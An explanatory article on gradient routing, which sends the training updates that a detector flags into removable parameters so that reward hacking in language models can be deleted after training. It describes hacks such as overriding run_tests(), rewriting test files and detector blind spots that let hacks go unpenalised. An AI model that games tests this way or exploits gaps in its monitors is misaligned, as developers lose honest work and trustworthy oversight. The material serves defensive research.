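# Routing training updates with an imperfect detector of unwanted behaviour

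## What does it mean to route training updates with a detector?

Gradient routing is a method of training neural networks in which the developer chooses which parameters each training example may change. The developer can combine it with a detector, meaning any classifier that flags training examples as containing unwanted behaviour. Flagged examples then change only a removable set of parameters, which the developer deletes when training ends. Researchers proposed the method in 2024 and have since tested it mostly on small models.

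*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a typical case, in a coding environment built for Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The model writes code to solve programming problems. It gets a reward of 3.0 if the code passes a set of unit tests (short checks with known answers) and 0.5 if the code compiles. A function called run_tests() runs the tests, but the model's own code can redefine that function. A program can therefore pass by replacing run_tests() with a function that never reports a failure, even if the rest of the code is wrong. Nobody prompted the model to do this or trained it on examples, but on the standard set of problems it did so in every training run that had no safeguard.

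Suppose the developer adds a detector that checks each program and catches some of the rewritten tests. It might be a larger language model acting as a judge, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. Wong and colleagues used both. The developer then has to decide what to do with the detector's flags, some of which are wrong.

### From a reward to a change in the model

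A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, of which Qwen3-4B has about four billion. Training changes them in small steps. For each example the training software computes a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the training objective asks for. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which has one entry per parameter and gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Every parameter moves a little in the opposite direction. For a batch of n examples with losses L₁ to Lₙ, parameters θ and step size η, the basic update is:

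θ ← θ − (η/n) · (∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇Lₙ)

The sum has one term per example, and each term has one entry per parameter, so the terms form a grid with examples down the side and parameters across the top. The software adds up each column to get the update. In gradient routing, the developer sets chosen cells to zero before the addition, so that the example in a cell's row has no effect on the parameter in its column.

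Reinforcement learning uses the same update process, but without a correct answer to imitate. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the environment scores them, and the update makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Wong and colleagues used a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with 16 attempts per problem. To simplify their rewards, suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. Three attempts solve the problem honestly, one passes by rewriting the tests, and twelve fail. The average reward is 4/16, or 0.25. Each passing attempt therefore scores 0.75 above the average, and this gap (the "advantage") determines how strongly the update pushes the model towards that attempt. GRPO also divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.

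An attempt that rewrites the test gets exactly as much reinforcement as an honest solution. On a harder problem, where none of the 16 attempts is an honest success, a single rewrite earns a reward 0.94 above the average and is the only attempt that the update strengthens. The updated model produces the next batch of attempts, so rewrites appear a little more often, earn reward again and become more common still.

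This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward in a way the developer did not intend. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines it in a way that a computer can check. In its environment, a model must combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target (for instance, 44, 19 and 35 must make 98) and return two files, one with the solution and one with the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An attempt counts as a hack when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, and the hack rate is the share of a model's attempts that are hacks.

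Training in that environment uses only the proxy. The researchers can compute the true reward because the task is simple arithmetic, but on most real tasks this is difficult or impossible, and the developer has to settle for a detector. The problem also occurs in larger models. On CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, the estimated probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

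### Penalise, discard or route

The most direct way to use a flag is to subtract a penalty from the reward. If the detector flags the rewrite in the group of 16 and the penalty is 1, the rewrite's reward drops from 1 to 0. This puts it below the group average, so the update makes the rewrite less likely.

Filtering, which Wong and colleagues call screening, drops flagged attempts from training. In the grid, the rewrite's whole row becomes zero, so the model learns neither to repeat that attempt nor to avoid it.

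With routing, the rewrite stays in training and keeps its reward of 1, but its row has zeros in most columns. It can change only the forget parameters, a removable set meant to hold the unwanted behaviour. It does not change the retain parameters, which are the trained parameters that stay in the model. Unflagged attempts update both sets. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for language models, called GRAFT, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. In GRAFT, both sets are new neurons added to an existing model whose original parameters stay fixed. Both sets are active while the model makes its attempts. After training, the developer switches off the forget parameters, a step called ablation, and uses the rest as the deployed configuration.

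Unlike a penalty, routing leaves the reward unchanged. Under the penalty, a rewrite earns 0 if the detector catches it and 1 if the detector misses it, so training favours the rewrites that the detector misses. Filtering removes the caught rewrites from training without penalising them, but this leaves only the missed ones, which still earn full reward. Under routing, caught and missed rewrites both earn 1, so a hack gains no extra reward by going undetected. The detector instead affects where the model stores what it learns from an attempt.

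The drawback is that a model in the middle of routed training may hack a great deal, because the developer has not reduced the incentive to hack. After ablation, the deployed model will still hack if the retain parameters have also learned to, and unflagged hacks do update those parameters.

### Counting the detector's mistakes

How serious that is depends partly on how many hacks go unflagged. Take 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are hacks, and a detector that gets most of them right:

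| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest attempts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The 40 unflagged hacks are false negatives, or misses. The 45 flagged honest attempts are false positives, or false alarms. Recall is the share of hacks that the detector flags, here 60/100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged attempts that are hacks, here 60/105, or 57%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest attempts that the detector flags, here 45/900, or 5%. A detector usually produces a score, and the developer must choose the threshold at which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold raises recall but causes more false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the thresholds of their main detectors using the same 5% false-positive rate.

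Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide in this setting. The detector in the table is right 91.5% of the time, but a useless one that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time. Precision also needs care, because it depends on how common hacking is. If only 10 of the 1,000 attempts were hacks, as might happen early in training, a detector with the same 60% recall and 5% false-positive rate would produce 6 correct flags and about 50 false alarms, for a precision of 11%. If 500 attempts were hacks, its precision would be 92%.

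Under routing, the 60 flagged hacks update only the forget parameters, as the developer intends. The 45 honest attempts flagged by mistake also update only those parameters, so the model loses some capability when the developer deletes them. The remaining 895 attempts, including 40 hacks the detector missed, update both sets of parameters.

So hacks make up 4.5% of what the retain parameters train on, compared with 10% without a detector. That is an improvement, but 4.5% is not obviously safe. Khalifa and colleagues found that fine-tuning on data with hacks in about 1.2% of the examples was enough to make several models hack heavily in later reinforcement learning. The same models did not hack without that fine-tuning.

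Filtering would leave the same 40 hacks among the same 895 attempts, so the flag counts are no reason to prefer routing to filtering. If routing suppresses hacking better, it must be because the 40 missed hacks change the retain parameters less when the forget parameters are present, or because fewer such hacks arise. The main empirical question about the method is whether either effect occurs, and how reliably.

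### Random misses and blind spots

The table also doesn't show which hacks the detector misses. Each hack might have a 40% chance of escaping, whatever it looks like. This would happen if human reviewers did the flagging and had time to read only a random 60% of the attempts. Wong and colleagues simulated random errors by randomly flipping some correct labels. These errors leave no pattern for a model to learn, because no way of writing a hack makes it more likely to escape.

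A blind spot is a recognisable kind of unwanted behaviour that the detector never flags. Ward and colleagues deliberately gave their detector one in the arithmetic environment. It flags every attempt that replaces the test with one that passes trivially, but never one that keeps the test and deletes the check on how the solution uses the numbers, so that a number can appear more than once. If 60 of 100 hacks replace the test and 40 delete the check, the recall is 60%, the same as for the reviewers.

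The two detectors can differ in recall as soon as training starts to act on their flags. Suppose the developer penalises flagged attempts and the model moves entirely to deleting the check. Recall for the detector with the blind spot falls from 60% to zero, although the detector itself hasn't changed. The reviewers, who pick attempts at random, would still catch 60% of the new hacks. Recall measured before training therefore predicts later recall reasonably well when misses are random, but it can be badly wrong when the detector has a blind spot.

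Blind spots raise a different difficulty for routing, because the forget parameters receive many flagged examples of replaced tests but none of the deleted check. Ablation can remove the second behaviour only if it depends on something the forget parameters learned, such as a general tendency to tamper with the test file. When misses are random, the flagged hacks are a representative sample of all the hacks, so removing the missed ones depends much less on that kind of generalisation. A result obtained with random misses therefore may not hold for a detector with a blind spot, even at the same recall.

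### Where the method came from

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024) as a general way to control which regions of a network learn from which data. They multiplied gradients by masks, usually of ones and zeros, that varied between data points. Their goals were to train networks with an internal layout that people could understand, and to remove hazardous knowledge by deleting the region that held it. They did not focus on reward hacking in language models.

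They also suggested the method for training where reliable labels are scarce, especially where people have to supply them. They tested it on an agent moving around a five-by-five grid with two kinds of target square, one wanted and one unwanted. The training process had information about which kind the agent had reached in only some episodes. But the agent could observe in advance which squares were under oversight, so it could behave well on those and badly elsewhere. In the terms used above, the labels had a blind spot that the agent could recognise. In *Gradient Routing*, a talk on the paper he had supervised, Turner (2024) described the strategy as "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

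Cloud and colleagues argued for routing even when a developer could use the same labels to filter the data. They said that labels often miss some of the data that teaches the unwanted behaviour, and that routing the labelled part seemed to draw related learning from the unlabelled part into the same region.

Later work took up that claim in different settings. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) applied it to mislabelled harmful text during a language model's pretraining. Anthropic has described a related design, GRAM, which keeps specialised knowledge in small modules that a developer can delete. Ward and colleagues returned to reinforcement learning with GRAFT, this time using language models of up to eight billion parameters and detectors with deliberate blind spots.

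## How does the routing algorithm work, step by step?

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's output and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes how each parameter affected the loss. For a flagged example, gradient routing blocks part of the backward pass but leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the whole network still helps to produce the output.

### The general rule

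The software treats the network as a graph of nodes, each of which computes a value and passes it on to other nodes. Write D(v) for the rate at which the loss rises with the value at node v. The backward pass starts at the loss, where D is 1, and applies the chain rule of calculus to one node after another. Cloud and colleagues added a weight α to each connection, and this weight can differ between training examples. For example i, the rule becomes:

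Dᵢ(v) = Σ αᵢ(v,u) · Dᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over every node u that v feeds directly. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection, and a weight between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative weight reverses the signal, so the parameters behind it move in the direction that makes the network worse at the example.

Storing a weight for every connection and every example would take a great deal of memory. Cloud and colleagues instead masked the outputs of a few layers and used one mask for each class of data. The change to the code is small. It replaces a layer's output with:

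mask · output + (1 − mask) · stop(output)

The stop function keeps a value but blocks its gradient. The two terms always add up to the original output, so the forward pass does not change, but the gradient flows only through the first term.

In one test, the researchers trained a small language model on children's stories, aiming to remove what it learned from stories about trees and forests. The model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, which consists of a stack of blocks. Each block includes an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains a wide row of neurons. The researchers added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five blocks and routed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) to them. For the token "tree", which appeared only in the unwanted stories, the original neurons in those blocks had a weight of −0.75. Tokens common in both kinds of story had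 weights close to 1. After training, the researchers deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the rest of the model on 64 harmless stories to repair the damage. Later versions of the method make this repair during training.

For the agent in the five-by-five grid, the researchers used two small expert networks and a gate that mixed their outputs. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching either kind of square. When it reached a square under oversight, only the expert for that kind of square learned from the reward, and a separate loss trained the gate to rely on that expert. Episodes without oversight updated both experts and the gate. At test time, the researchers fixed the gate so that it used only the expert for the wanted square.

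Splitting a network into experts is an older idea than gradient routing. DEMix, for example, has a separate expert for each domain of text and runs only that expert on text from that domain. Cloud and colleagues compared the two approaches on the children's stories. When some of the unwanted stories had no label, deleting the DEMix expert for unwanted stories did not make the model worse at them, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled stories without the deleted expert running. In gradient routing, both parts of the network run on every unlabelled example, so what one part has already learned can affect what the other still has to learn.

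### Masking parameters instead of activations

The 2024 version masks the gradients of activations, the values that neurons pass on. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), instead computes all the gradients in the ordinary way, then sets those of the retain parameters to zero before the optimiser applies the update.

A toy network shows the difference. An early weight c belongs to the forget parameters and multiplies an input of 1. The result goes to two neurons, one retain and one forget. The weights into these neurons are 2 and 1, and the weights out of them are 3 and 1. The output is the sum of the two paths. Suppose c is 1 and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output. For a flagged example, the gradients are:

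| Weight | Ordinary training | Activation mask | Parameter mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forget weight c | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Into the retain neuron | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of the retain neuron | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Into the forget neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Out of the forget neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The activation mask has two unwanted effects. It blocks the signal on its way back through the retain neuron, so the early weight c gets a gradient of 1, although its true effect on the loss is 7. This is the disruption that Shilov and colleagues wanted to avoid, because the forget parameters learn from a distorted signal. The mask also fails to protect the weight out of the retain neuron. That weight comes after the neuron, so its gradient never passes through the mask, and the flagged example changes a parameter that will stay in the deployed model. The parameter mask avoids both problems. (A transformer also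 has connections that bypass each layer, so an activation mask distorts its gradients less than in this toy network.)

Their experiments support the change, although the models were small. On a mixture of English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, SGTM kept more English and removed more Spanish than the 2024 version at every labelling rate they tried. On Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted knowledge, the 2024 version's final losses were about equal to those of a model one-fifth of the way through training on filtered data.

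The comparison mixes several changes, because the 2024 version also leaves some layers unmasked. In a more specific test, Shilov and colleagues ran SGTM without masking the weights that lead out of the neurons and attention heads, which reopens the leak in the third row of the table. The model ended up slightly better at general text, but its balance between keeping general knowledge and losing biology was worse than with either full SGTM or simply filtering the data.

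### Three classes of data

SGTM sets aside a small part of every block as forget parameters. In the Wikipedia model, these were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons, along with their input and output weights. Almost everything else belongs to the retain parameters, usually including the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. In the bilingual model, however, the researchers let both languages update the embeddings because Spanish has many tokens that English lacks.

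The developer then sorts the training data into three classes:

| Class of data | Forward pass | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently unwanted | Whole network | Change | Stay the same |
| Uncertain | Whole network | Change | Change |
| Confidently harmless | Forget parameters set to zero | Stay the same | Change |

Unlike the other two classes, the confidently harmless data trains the network to work without its forget parameters, which is how it will run after ablation. An unwanted example in this class could be harmful because it would update only the retain parameters, while the forget parameters are off. In the uncertain class, it would at least update both sets. A developer should therefore put data in the harmless class only with good reason. The class does not have to be large. It held 25% of the English stories in the bilingual experiment and 10%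 of the non-biology articles in the Wikipedia one.

In both experiments, however, the researchers split the data not labelled as unwanted between the uncertain and harmless classes at random, rather than by a classifier's confidence. The results therefore do not show how well the scheme works when the uncertain class contains the hardest cases.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar rule to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Among the experts, hazardous text updates only a removable group, and general text updates only the original ones. When the model reads general text, the software sets the router's scores for the removable experts to minus infinity so that the router never picks them. The attention layers and embeddings stay fixed. Both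 kinds of text still update the router, so the separation is incomplete.

### One training step in GRAFT

SGTM trains a model from scratch on a fixed collection of text, whereas GRAFT, the system from Ward and colleagues, adds neurons to a finished model. The new neurons sit in the MLP of every block and form two groups, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. For an input x, the enlarged MLP computes:

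MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

Here g_R and g_F are the outputs of the retain and forget adapters. The new neurons' output weights start at zero, so the adapters have no effect when training begins. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, each adapter had 64 neurons per block, and the two adapters together added about 0.7% to the model's size. The original parameters never change, so training cannot introduce new hacks into them, but ablation cannot remove a tendency to hack that was already there.

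GRAFT then repeats these steps:

1. With both adapters on, the model makes a batch of attempts in the target environment, where hacking is possible.
2. With only the retain adapter on, it makes a smaller batch of attempts in an anchor environment, ideally one where hacking is impossible.
3. The detector divides the target attempts into flagged and unflagged ones. Their rewards stay the same.
4. The software computes an advantage for each attempt.
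5. It computes one gradient for each adapter.
6. The optimiser uses these gradients to change the adapters.

After the last step, the developer ablates the forget adapter.

### Why flagged attempts leave the baseline

GRAFT keeps GRPO's formula for the advantage but changes the group average, which serves as the baseline:

A = (r − mean reward of the unflagged attempts) / (standard deviation of all rewards + ε)

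Here r is the attempt's reward, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the detector flags every attempt in the group, the baseline is the ordinary average.

In a group of 16 attempts where the model hacks a lot, ten might be flagged hacks with a reward of 1, one an honest success with a reward of 1, and five failures with a reward of 0. The ordinary baseline would be 11/16, or 0.69. Before division by the spread, the honest success would be 0.31 above this baseline and each failure 0.69 below it.

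The retain adapter learns only from the six unflagged attempts. With the ordinary baseline, their advantages would add up to −3.1, so the adapter would get one weak push towards the honest solution and five strong pushes away from the failures. Ward and colleagues found that a negative total like this made performance less stable once the retain adapter was used alone. With GRAFT's baseline of 1/6, the honest success has an advantage of 0.83 and each failure has an advantage of −0.17. The six advantages add up to zero, and the push towards the honest solution is much stronger.

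Ward and colleagues justify the change with a standard result about this kind of reinforcement learning. Subtracting the same constant from every reward in a group does not change the average update, because making some attempts more likely must make others less likely. This result applies to updates that use all the attempts, but the retain adapter uses only some of them, so the choice of baseline does affect its average update.

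An unflagged attempt's baseline includes its own reward, which shrinks its advantage, especially when almost every attempt is a flagged hack. With six unflagged attempts, the advantage is five-sixths of what it would be if the baseline left that attempt out. If there is a single honest success among 15 flagged hacks, its baseline equals its own reward, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

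The change does not favour missed hacks over caught ones. If one of the five failures had instead been a hack that the detector missed, it would have earned the same reward as the flagged hacks and, because all attempts in a group share one baseline, the same advantage.

### The two gradients

Attempts in a group affect one another only through the advantages. Once these are fixed, the loss for the batch is a sum with one term per attempt, so the software can route each attempt separately. Write L(unflagged), L(flagged) and L(anchor) for the summed losses of the three kinds of attempt, and N for the total number of attempts. The gradient for the retain adapter is:

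g_R = (1/N) · ∇_R [ L(unflagged) + 0 · L(flagged) + L(anchor) ]

The gradient for the forget adapter is:

g_F = (1/N) · ∇_F [ L(unflagged) + 2 · L(flagged) ]

The symbols ∇_R and ∇_F stand for the gradient with respect to each adapter's parameters. The zero in the formula for g_R is the routing mask. Anchor attempts do not appear in the formula for g_F because the forget adapter is off when the model makes them.

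Ordinary training software averages the losses in a batch before computing gradients, which would mix flagged and unflagged attempts. A simple implementation of GRAFT therefore needs a separate forward pass for each kind of attempt. Ward and colleagues wrote custom code that avoids most of this extra work.

### Why flagged gradients count double

The factor of 2 in the formula for g_F prevents the detector from affecting the reward indirectly. Suppose two hacks have the same advantage, and the detector catches only one. The missed hack updates both adapters, both of which make that kind of hack more likely. The caught hack updates only the forget adapter. Without the doubling, the model would learn caught hacks about half as fast as missed ones and drift towards the missed ones, as it would under a mild reward penalty.

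For a small step of plain gradient descent with step size η, the size of the effect is easy to write down. Let R and F be the lengths of the gradients of the attempt's log-probability with respect to the retain and forget adapters. An attempt with advantage A then gains approximately this much log-probability:

- Unflagged: η · A · (R² + F²)
- Flagged, without doubling: η · A · F²
- Flagged, with doubling: η · A · 2F²

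The first and last amounts are equal if R equals F. That is a reasonable assumption early in training, when the two adapters have the same size and have learned little. Ward and colleagues say that the correction depends on the adapters having equal numbers of parameters. R and F are unlikely to stay exactly equal. If the forget adapter becomes more sensitive to hacks than the retain adapter, F is larger than R and the model learns caught hacks slightly faster than missed ones. If it becomes less sensitive, the model learns missed hacks faster.

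### Why Adam needs a change

Most language-model training uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. A parameter whose gradients are always small therefore moves about as fast as one whose gradients are always large. This would cancel much of the effect of the 0 and the 2 in GRAFT's formulas.

Suppose the detector flags 90% of the attempts, every attempt contributes equally to the gradient, and there are no anchor attempts. If an adapter's gradient without routing has size 1, routing reduces the retain adapter's gradient to 0.1 and raises the forget adapter's to 0.1 + 2 × 0.9, or 1.9. Ordinary Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so both adapters take steps of size 1. The retain adapter would therefore take full-size steps based only on the 10% of attempts that the detector did not flag. If some of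 these were missed hacks, the adapter would learn them much faster than the developer intended.

GRAFT solves this by keeping two versions of each gradient. The routed gradient g has the coefficients 0 and 2, and the unrouted gradient ḡ has 1 in both places. Adam keeps two running averages, m for the direction of the update and v for the size of the gradient:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · ḡ²

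The constants β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old values fade from the averages, and the step is proportional to m/√v. Ordinary Adam would use g in both lines. With the unrouted gradient in the second line, the steps in the example are 0.1 and 1.9, which add up to 2, the same total as in a run without routing.

### Anchor updates

Steps that use the target environment always run the model with both adapters on, so they don't ensure that it works with the retain adapter alone, which is how the developer will deploy it. Anchor updates address this by training the model with the forget adapter off and changing only the retain adapter. They serve the same purpose as the confidently harmless data in SGTM. Unflagged target attempts correspond to SGTM's uncertain class, because an attempt that the detector doesn't flag may still be dishonest.

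For Qwen3-8B, the target environment was Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which the model can edit its own test. The anchor environment was a set of medium and hard programming problems from the coding-practice website LeetCode, which also used Python but gave the model no way to hack. Each batch had 1,024 target attempts and 64 anchor attempts, so anchors were about 6% of the total.

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six toy environments. They had trouble finding a suitable separate task for it, so the model made its anchor attempts, which were 20% of each batch, in the target environment. The researchers subtracted 2 from the reward of every flagged anchor attempt. This version of GRAFT is partly a reward penalty, since the retain adapter is trained directly on some of what the detector catches. The toy-environment results therefore come from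 a mixture of the two methods, while the Countdown-Code results come from routing without any penalty.

An anchor environment that allows hacking is risky in reinforcement learning. If the model hacks in an anchor attempt and earns a reward, the update makes the retain adapter, which the developer will keep, more likely to hack in the next attempt. Hacking can then grow more frequent as training continues.

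### Why the adapters have their own neurons

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the most common way to add a small number of trainable parameters to a language model. It keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. A developer could use one LoRA adapter for retain and another for forget. Ward and colleagues tried this and found that it separated the behaviours less well than adapters with their own neurons, but they do not report figures for the comparison.

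Their explanation starts from an extreme case in which each adapter can be any matrix at all. The network then uses the sum:

W + Δ_R + Δ_F

Increasing an entry of Δ_R by 0.01 has the same effect on the output as increasing the same entry of Δ_F by 0.01. The two adapters therefore have identical gradients on every unflagged example, whatever they have learned so far, and a missed hack would change the retain and forget adapters identically. Real LoRA adapters are more restricted than this, and the researchers expect a weaker form of the same problem.

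Adapters with their own neurons do not share a matrix. Each neuron responds to the input through its own weights, so the same example can produce different gradients in the two adapters. For instance, if the forget adapter already has a neuron that responds to test tampering, a hack that the detector misses can strengthen that neuron without creating a similar one in the retain adapter, though the design does not guarantee this.

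### The version for supervised fine-tuning

GRAFT also works when the model imitates a fixed set of examples instead of making its own attempts. Training then uses the ordinary text-prediction loss, so there are no rewards, advantages or baselines. The routing mask, the doubled gradient for flagged examples and the modified Adam stay the same.

Ward and colleagues used this version to train Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, on records of other AI models solving programming tasks at the command line. Half of the records contained reward hacking. The researchers labelled a random 20% of the hacking records, or 10% of all the data, and these updated only the forget adapter. About 44% of the unlabelled records contained hacking. A random 1% of the unlabelled records served as anchors, and the rest updated both adapters.

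Many of the anchor examples therefore taught the retain adapter to hack, with the forget adapter switched off. Ward and colleagues argue that a little of this training is tolerable in supervised fine-tuning because the data is fixed, so a model that learns to hack a little from these examples does not produce more hacking examples for the next step.

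## Why not simply penalise or discard what the detector flags?

Penalties and filtering are much easier to add to a training run than routing because they need no extra parameters or ablation. A developer with a very good detector may need nothing else. With a weaker detector, however, both methods leave the undetected hacks among the best-rewarded attempts in the batch. An example with a group of four answers shows how this happens and how much routing helps.

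### One group of four answers

In one of their toy environments, Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M to answer simple questions about household objects. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.0. On questions about colour, the model can hack the reward by adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite", which earns another 0.1. The detector flags three of these words but never "indeed".

Suppose the model gives four answers when asked what colour a banana is. The last four columns of the table show each answer's advantage, calculated with the population standard deviation as the spread. Filtering recalculates the average and the spread from the answers that remain, as in Wong and colleagues' version.

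| Answer | Reward | Flagged | No detector | Penalty of 2 | Filtering | Routing (retain adapter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1.0 | No | +0.42 | +0.92 | −1.00 | −0.12 |
| Actually yellow | 1.1 | Yes | +0.65 | −0.57 | dropped | masked |
| Indeed yellow | 1.1 | No | +0.65 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.12 |
| Actually green | 0.1 | Yes | −1.72 | −1.35 | dropped | masked |

The penalty cuts the reward for "actually yellow" from 1.1 to −0.9, so the update makes that answer less likely. The update strongly reinforces the plain answer, as the developer wants, but it reinforces "indeed yellow" slightly more. A larger penalty would not reverse that order, because it changes only the rewards of flagged answers. Ward and colleagues tried penalties of 2, 5 and 10 and settled on 10 for this environment. In this group, a penalty of 10 would give the plain answer +0.99 and "indeed yellow", the hack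 the detector missed, +1.01.

GRPO magnifies this small gap as training goes on. Once the model has stopped giving flagged answers, a group might contain two plain answers and two with "indeed". The rewards are then 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, with an average of 1.05 and a spread of 0.05, so the plain answers have an advantage of −1 and the hacks +1. The model moves away from plain answers as fast as it would if they were wrong. In Ward and colleagues' runs, the penalty led to a model that consistently used "indeed".

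Filtering reaches this point immediately. It removes the two flagged answers, leaving only the plain answer, with an advantage of −1, and the missed hack, with an advantage of +1.

Routing does better in this group. The unflagged answers average 1.05, but the spread of all four rewards is 0.42, so the retain adapter gets a push of only −0.12 on the plain answer and +0.12 on the missed hack. These pushes are about an eighth as strong as under filtering, but they still make the missed hack slightly more likely and the plain answer slightly less likely in the part of the model that the developer will keep.

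Even this improvement depends on the wrong answer, whose low reward widens the spread of rewards. If the model had given a second plain answer instead of "actually green", the missed hack would get +1.33 under routing and +1.41 under filtering. For a single batch, routing may protect the retain adapter only slightly better than filtering.

The more dependable protection comes over many batches. With routing, "actually yellow" keeps the same advantage as "indeed yellow", so the full model has no incentive to switch words. A penalty or filtering would create that incentive.

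### How large a penalty has to be

If the detector's misses are random, a penalty can deter hacking as long as it is large enough.

Let R be the reward for a hack that escapes, P the penalty and r the recall. A caught hack earns R − P, so the average hack earns:

(1 − r) · R + r · (R − P) = R − rP

Let b be the fallback reward, meaning what the model would earn on average if it did not hack. Hacking stops paying when R − rP is less than b, which means that:

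P > (R − b) / r

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) describe a case where the penalty was too small in *Steering RL Training*, an earlier benchmark that used the same coding environment as their 2026 paper. An undetected hack earned 3.5 (3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for the format), and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. The detector caught 90% of hacks and the penalty was 3, so the average hack earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, still more than a failure. The formula gives a minimum penalty of 3/0.9, or 3.33. With a penalty of 4, the average hack would earn −0.1.

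The minimum penalty rises quickly as recall falls. At 30% recall, the penalty would have to exceed 10, and an honest solution flagged by mistake would then earn −6.5 instead of 3.5. No penalty is enough for hacks in a blind spot, where recall is zero even if the detector's overall recall is high.

False alarms raise the minimum further because they also reduce the reward for honest attempts. If the detector flags a share f of these, the fallback reward drops by fP, and the condition becomes:

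P > (R − b) / (r − f)

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, r is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so the penalty must exceed 3.75. If labels are right only half the time, r and f are both 0.5, so the penalty falls equally on hacks and honest attempts and can't deter hacking, however large it is.

The fallback reward also depends on the problem. If the model can solve a problem honestly with probability s, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s before any false alarms. In their later paper, Wong and colleagues assumed a solve rate of about 35% and compared the same 0.8 for hacking with about 1.25 for an honest attempt (0.5 + 3 × 0.35, minus 0.3 for false alarms). A penalty of 3 is therefore large enough for problems the model solves a third of the time, but too small for problems it never solves. The two rewards are equal at a solve rate of 20%, which was also the model's average on the training problems before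 training, so hacking earned more reward from the start on the harder problems in that set.

This may partly explain why easier problems reduce hacking. In the later paper, all runs without a detector ended in hacking on the standard problems, but only 60% did on an easy set, where the model's solve rate before training was 49%.

The formula compares average rewards, but GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which limits what a large penalty can achieve. Suppose one of 16 attempts at a hard problem is a hack and the other 15 are unflagged failures worth 0.5 each. If the detector misses the hack, its advantage is +3.87. If the detector catches it, a penalty of exactly 3 reduces its reward to 0.5, the same as a failure, so its advantage is zero and the model doesn't learn to avoid it. Any larger penalty gives it an advantage of −3.87. In groups like this one, training discourages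 hacking on average only if recall is above 50%, and a larger penalty cannot make up for lower recall. The size of the penalty matters more when a group contains several hacks.

### Thirty runs with imperfect detectors

*Steering RL Training* compared penalties with filtering directly. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems, then tested it on 113 others, sampling ten answers to each. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. When trained without a safeguard, it discovered the hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained model hacked in 79% of its answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also rewrote the tests.

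They tried five detectors:

- True labels, which the researchers could compute because they had the original tests.
- True labels with random errors, correct 90% of the time.
- True labels with random errors, correct 70% of the time.
- A simple probe on one of the model's last layers. The researchers trained it on examples of this hack and two related ones.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, with a prompt that described common ways of cheating on tests.

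They used each detector to apply a penalty of 3 and, in separate runs, to filter. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 30 runs. They measured hacking on test problems where it was possible, and coding performance as the share of problems solved when hacking was impossible.

Both methods worked well with true labels, with a hack rate of about 0% for the penalty and 0.9% for filtering. Both sets of models also solved more problems than a model trained in an environment without the loophole. Wong, Engels and Nanda had not expected this and did not establish why it happened. They suggested that the model might also learn something like test rewriting in the loophole-free environment, where it would be hard to notice.

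Models trained with less accurate detectors performed worse at coding. The correlation between a detector's accuracy during training and the model's final performance was 0.83 for filtering and 0.75 for penalties. When an honest solution is penalised, GRPO lowers the probability of the whole answer, including any good code in it. Filtering only drops the answer, so the model has fewer examples to learn from but isn't trained to avoid good code. Consistent with this, after adjusting for detector accuracy, filtered models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 4.3 points.

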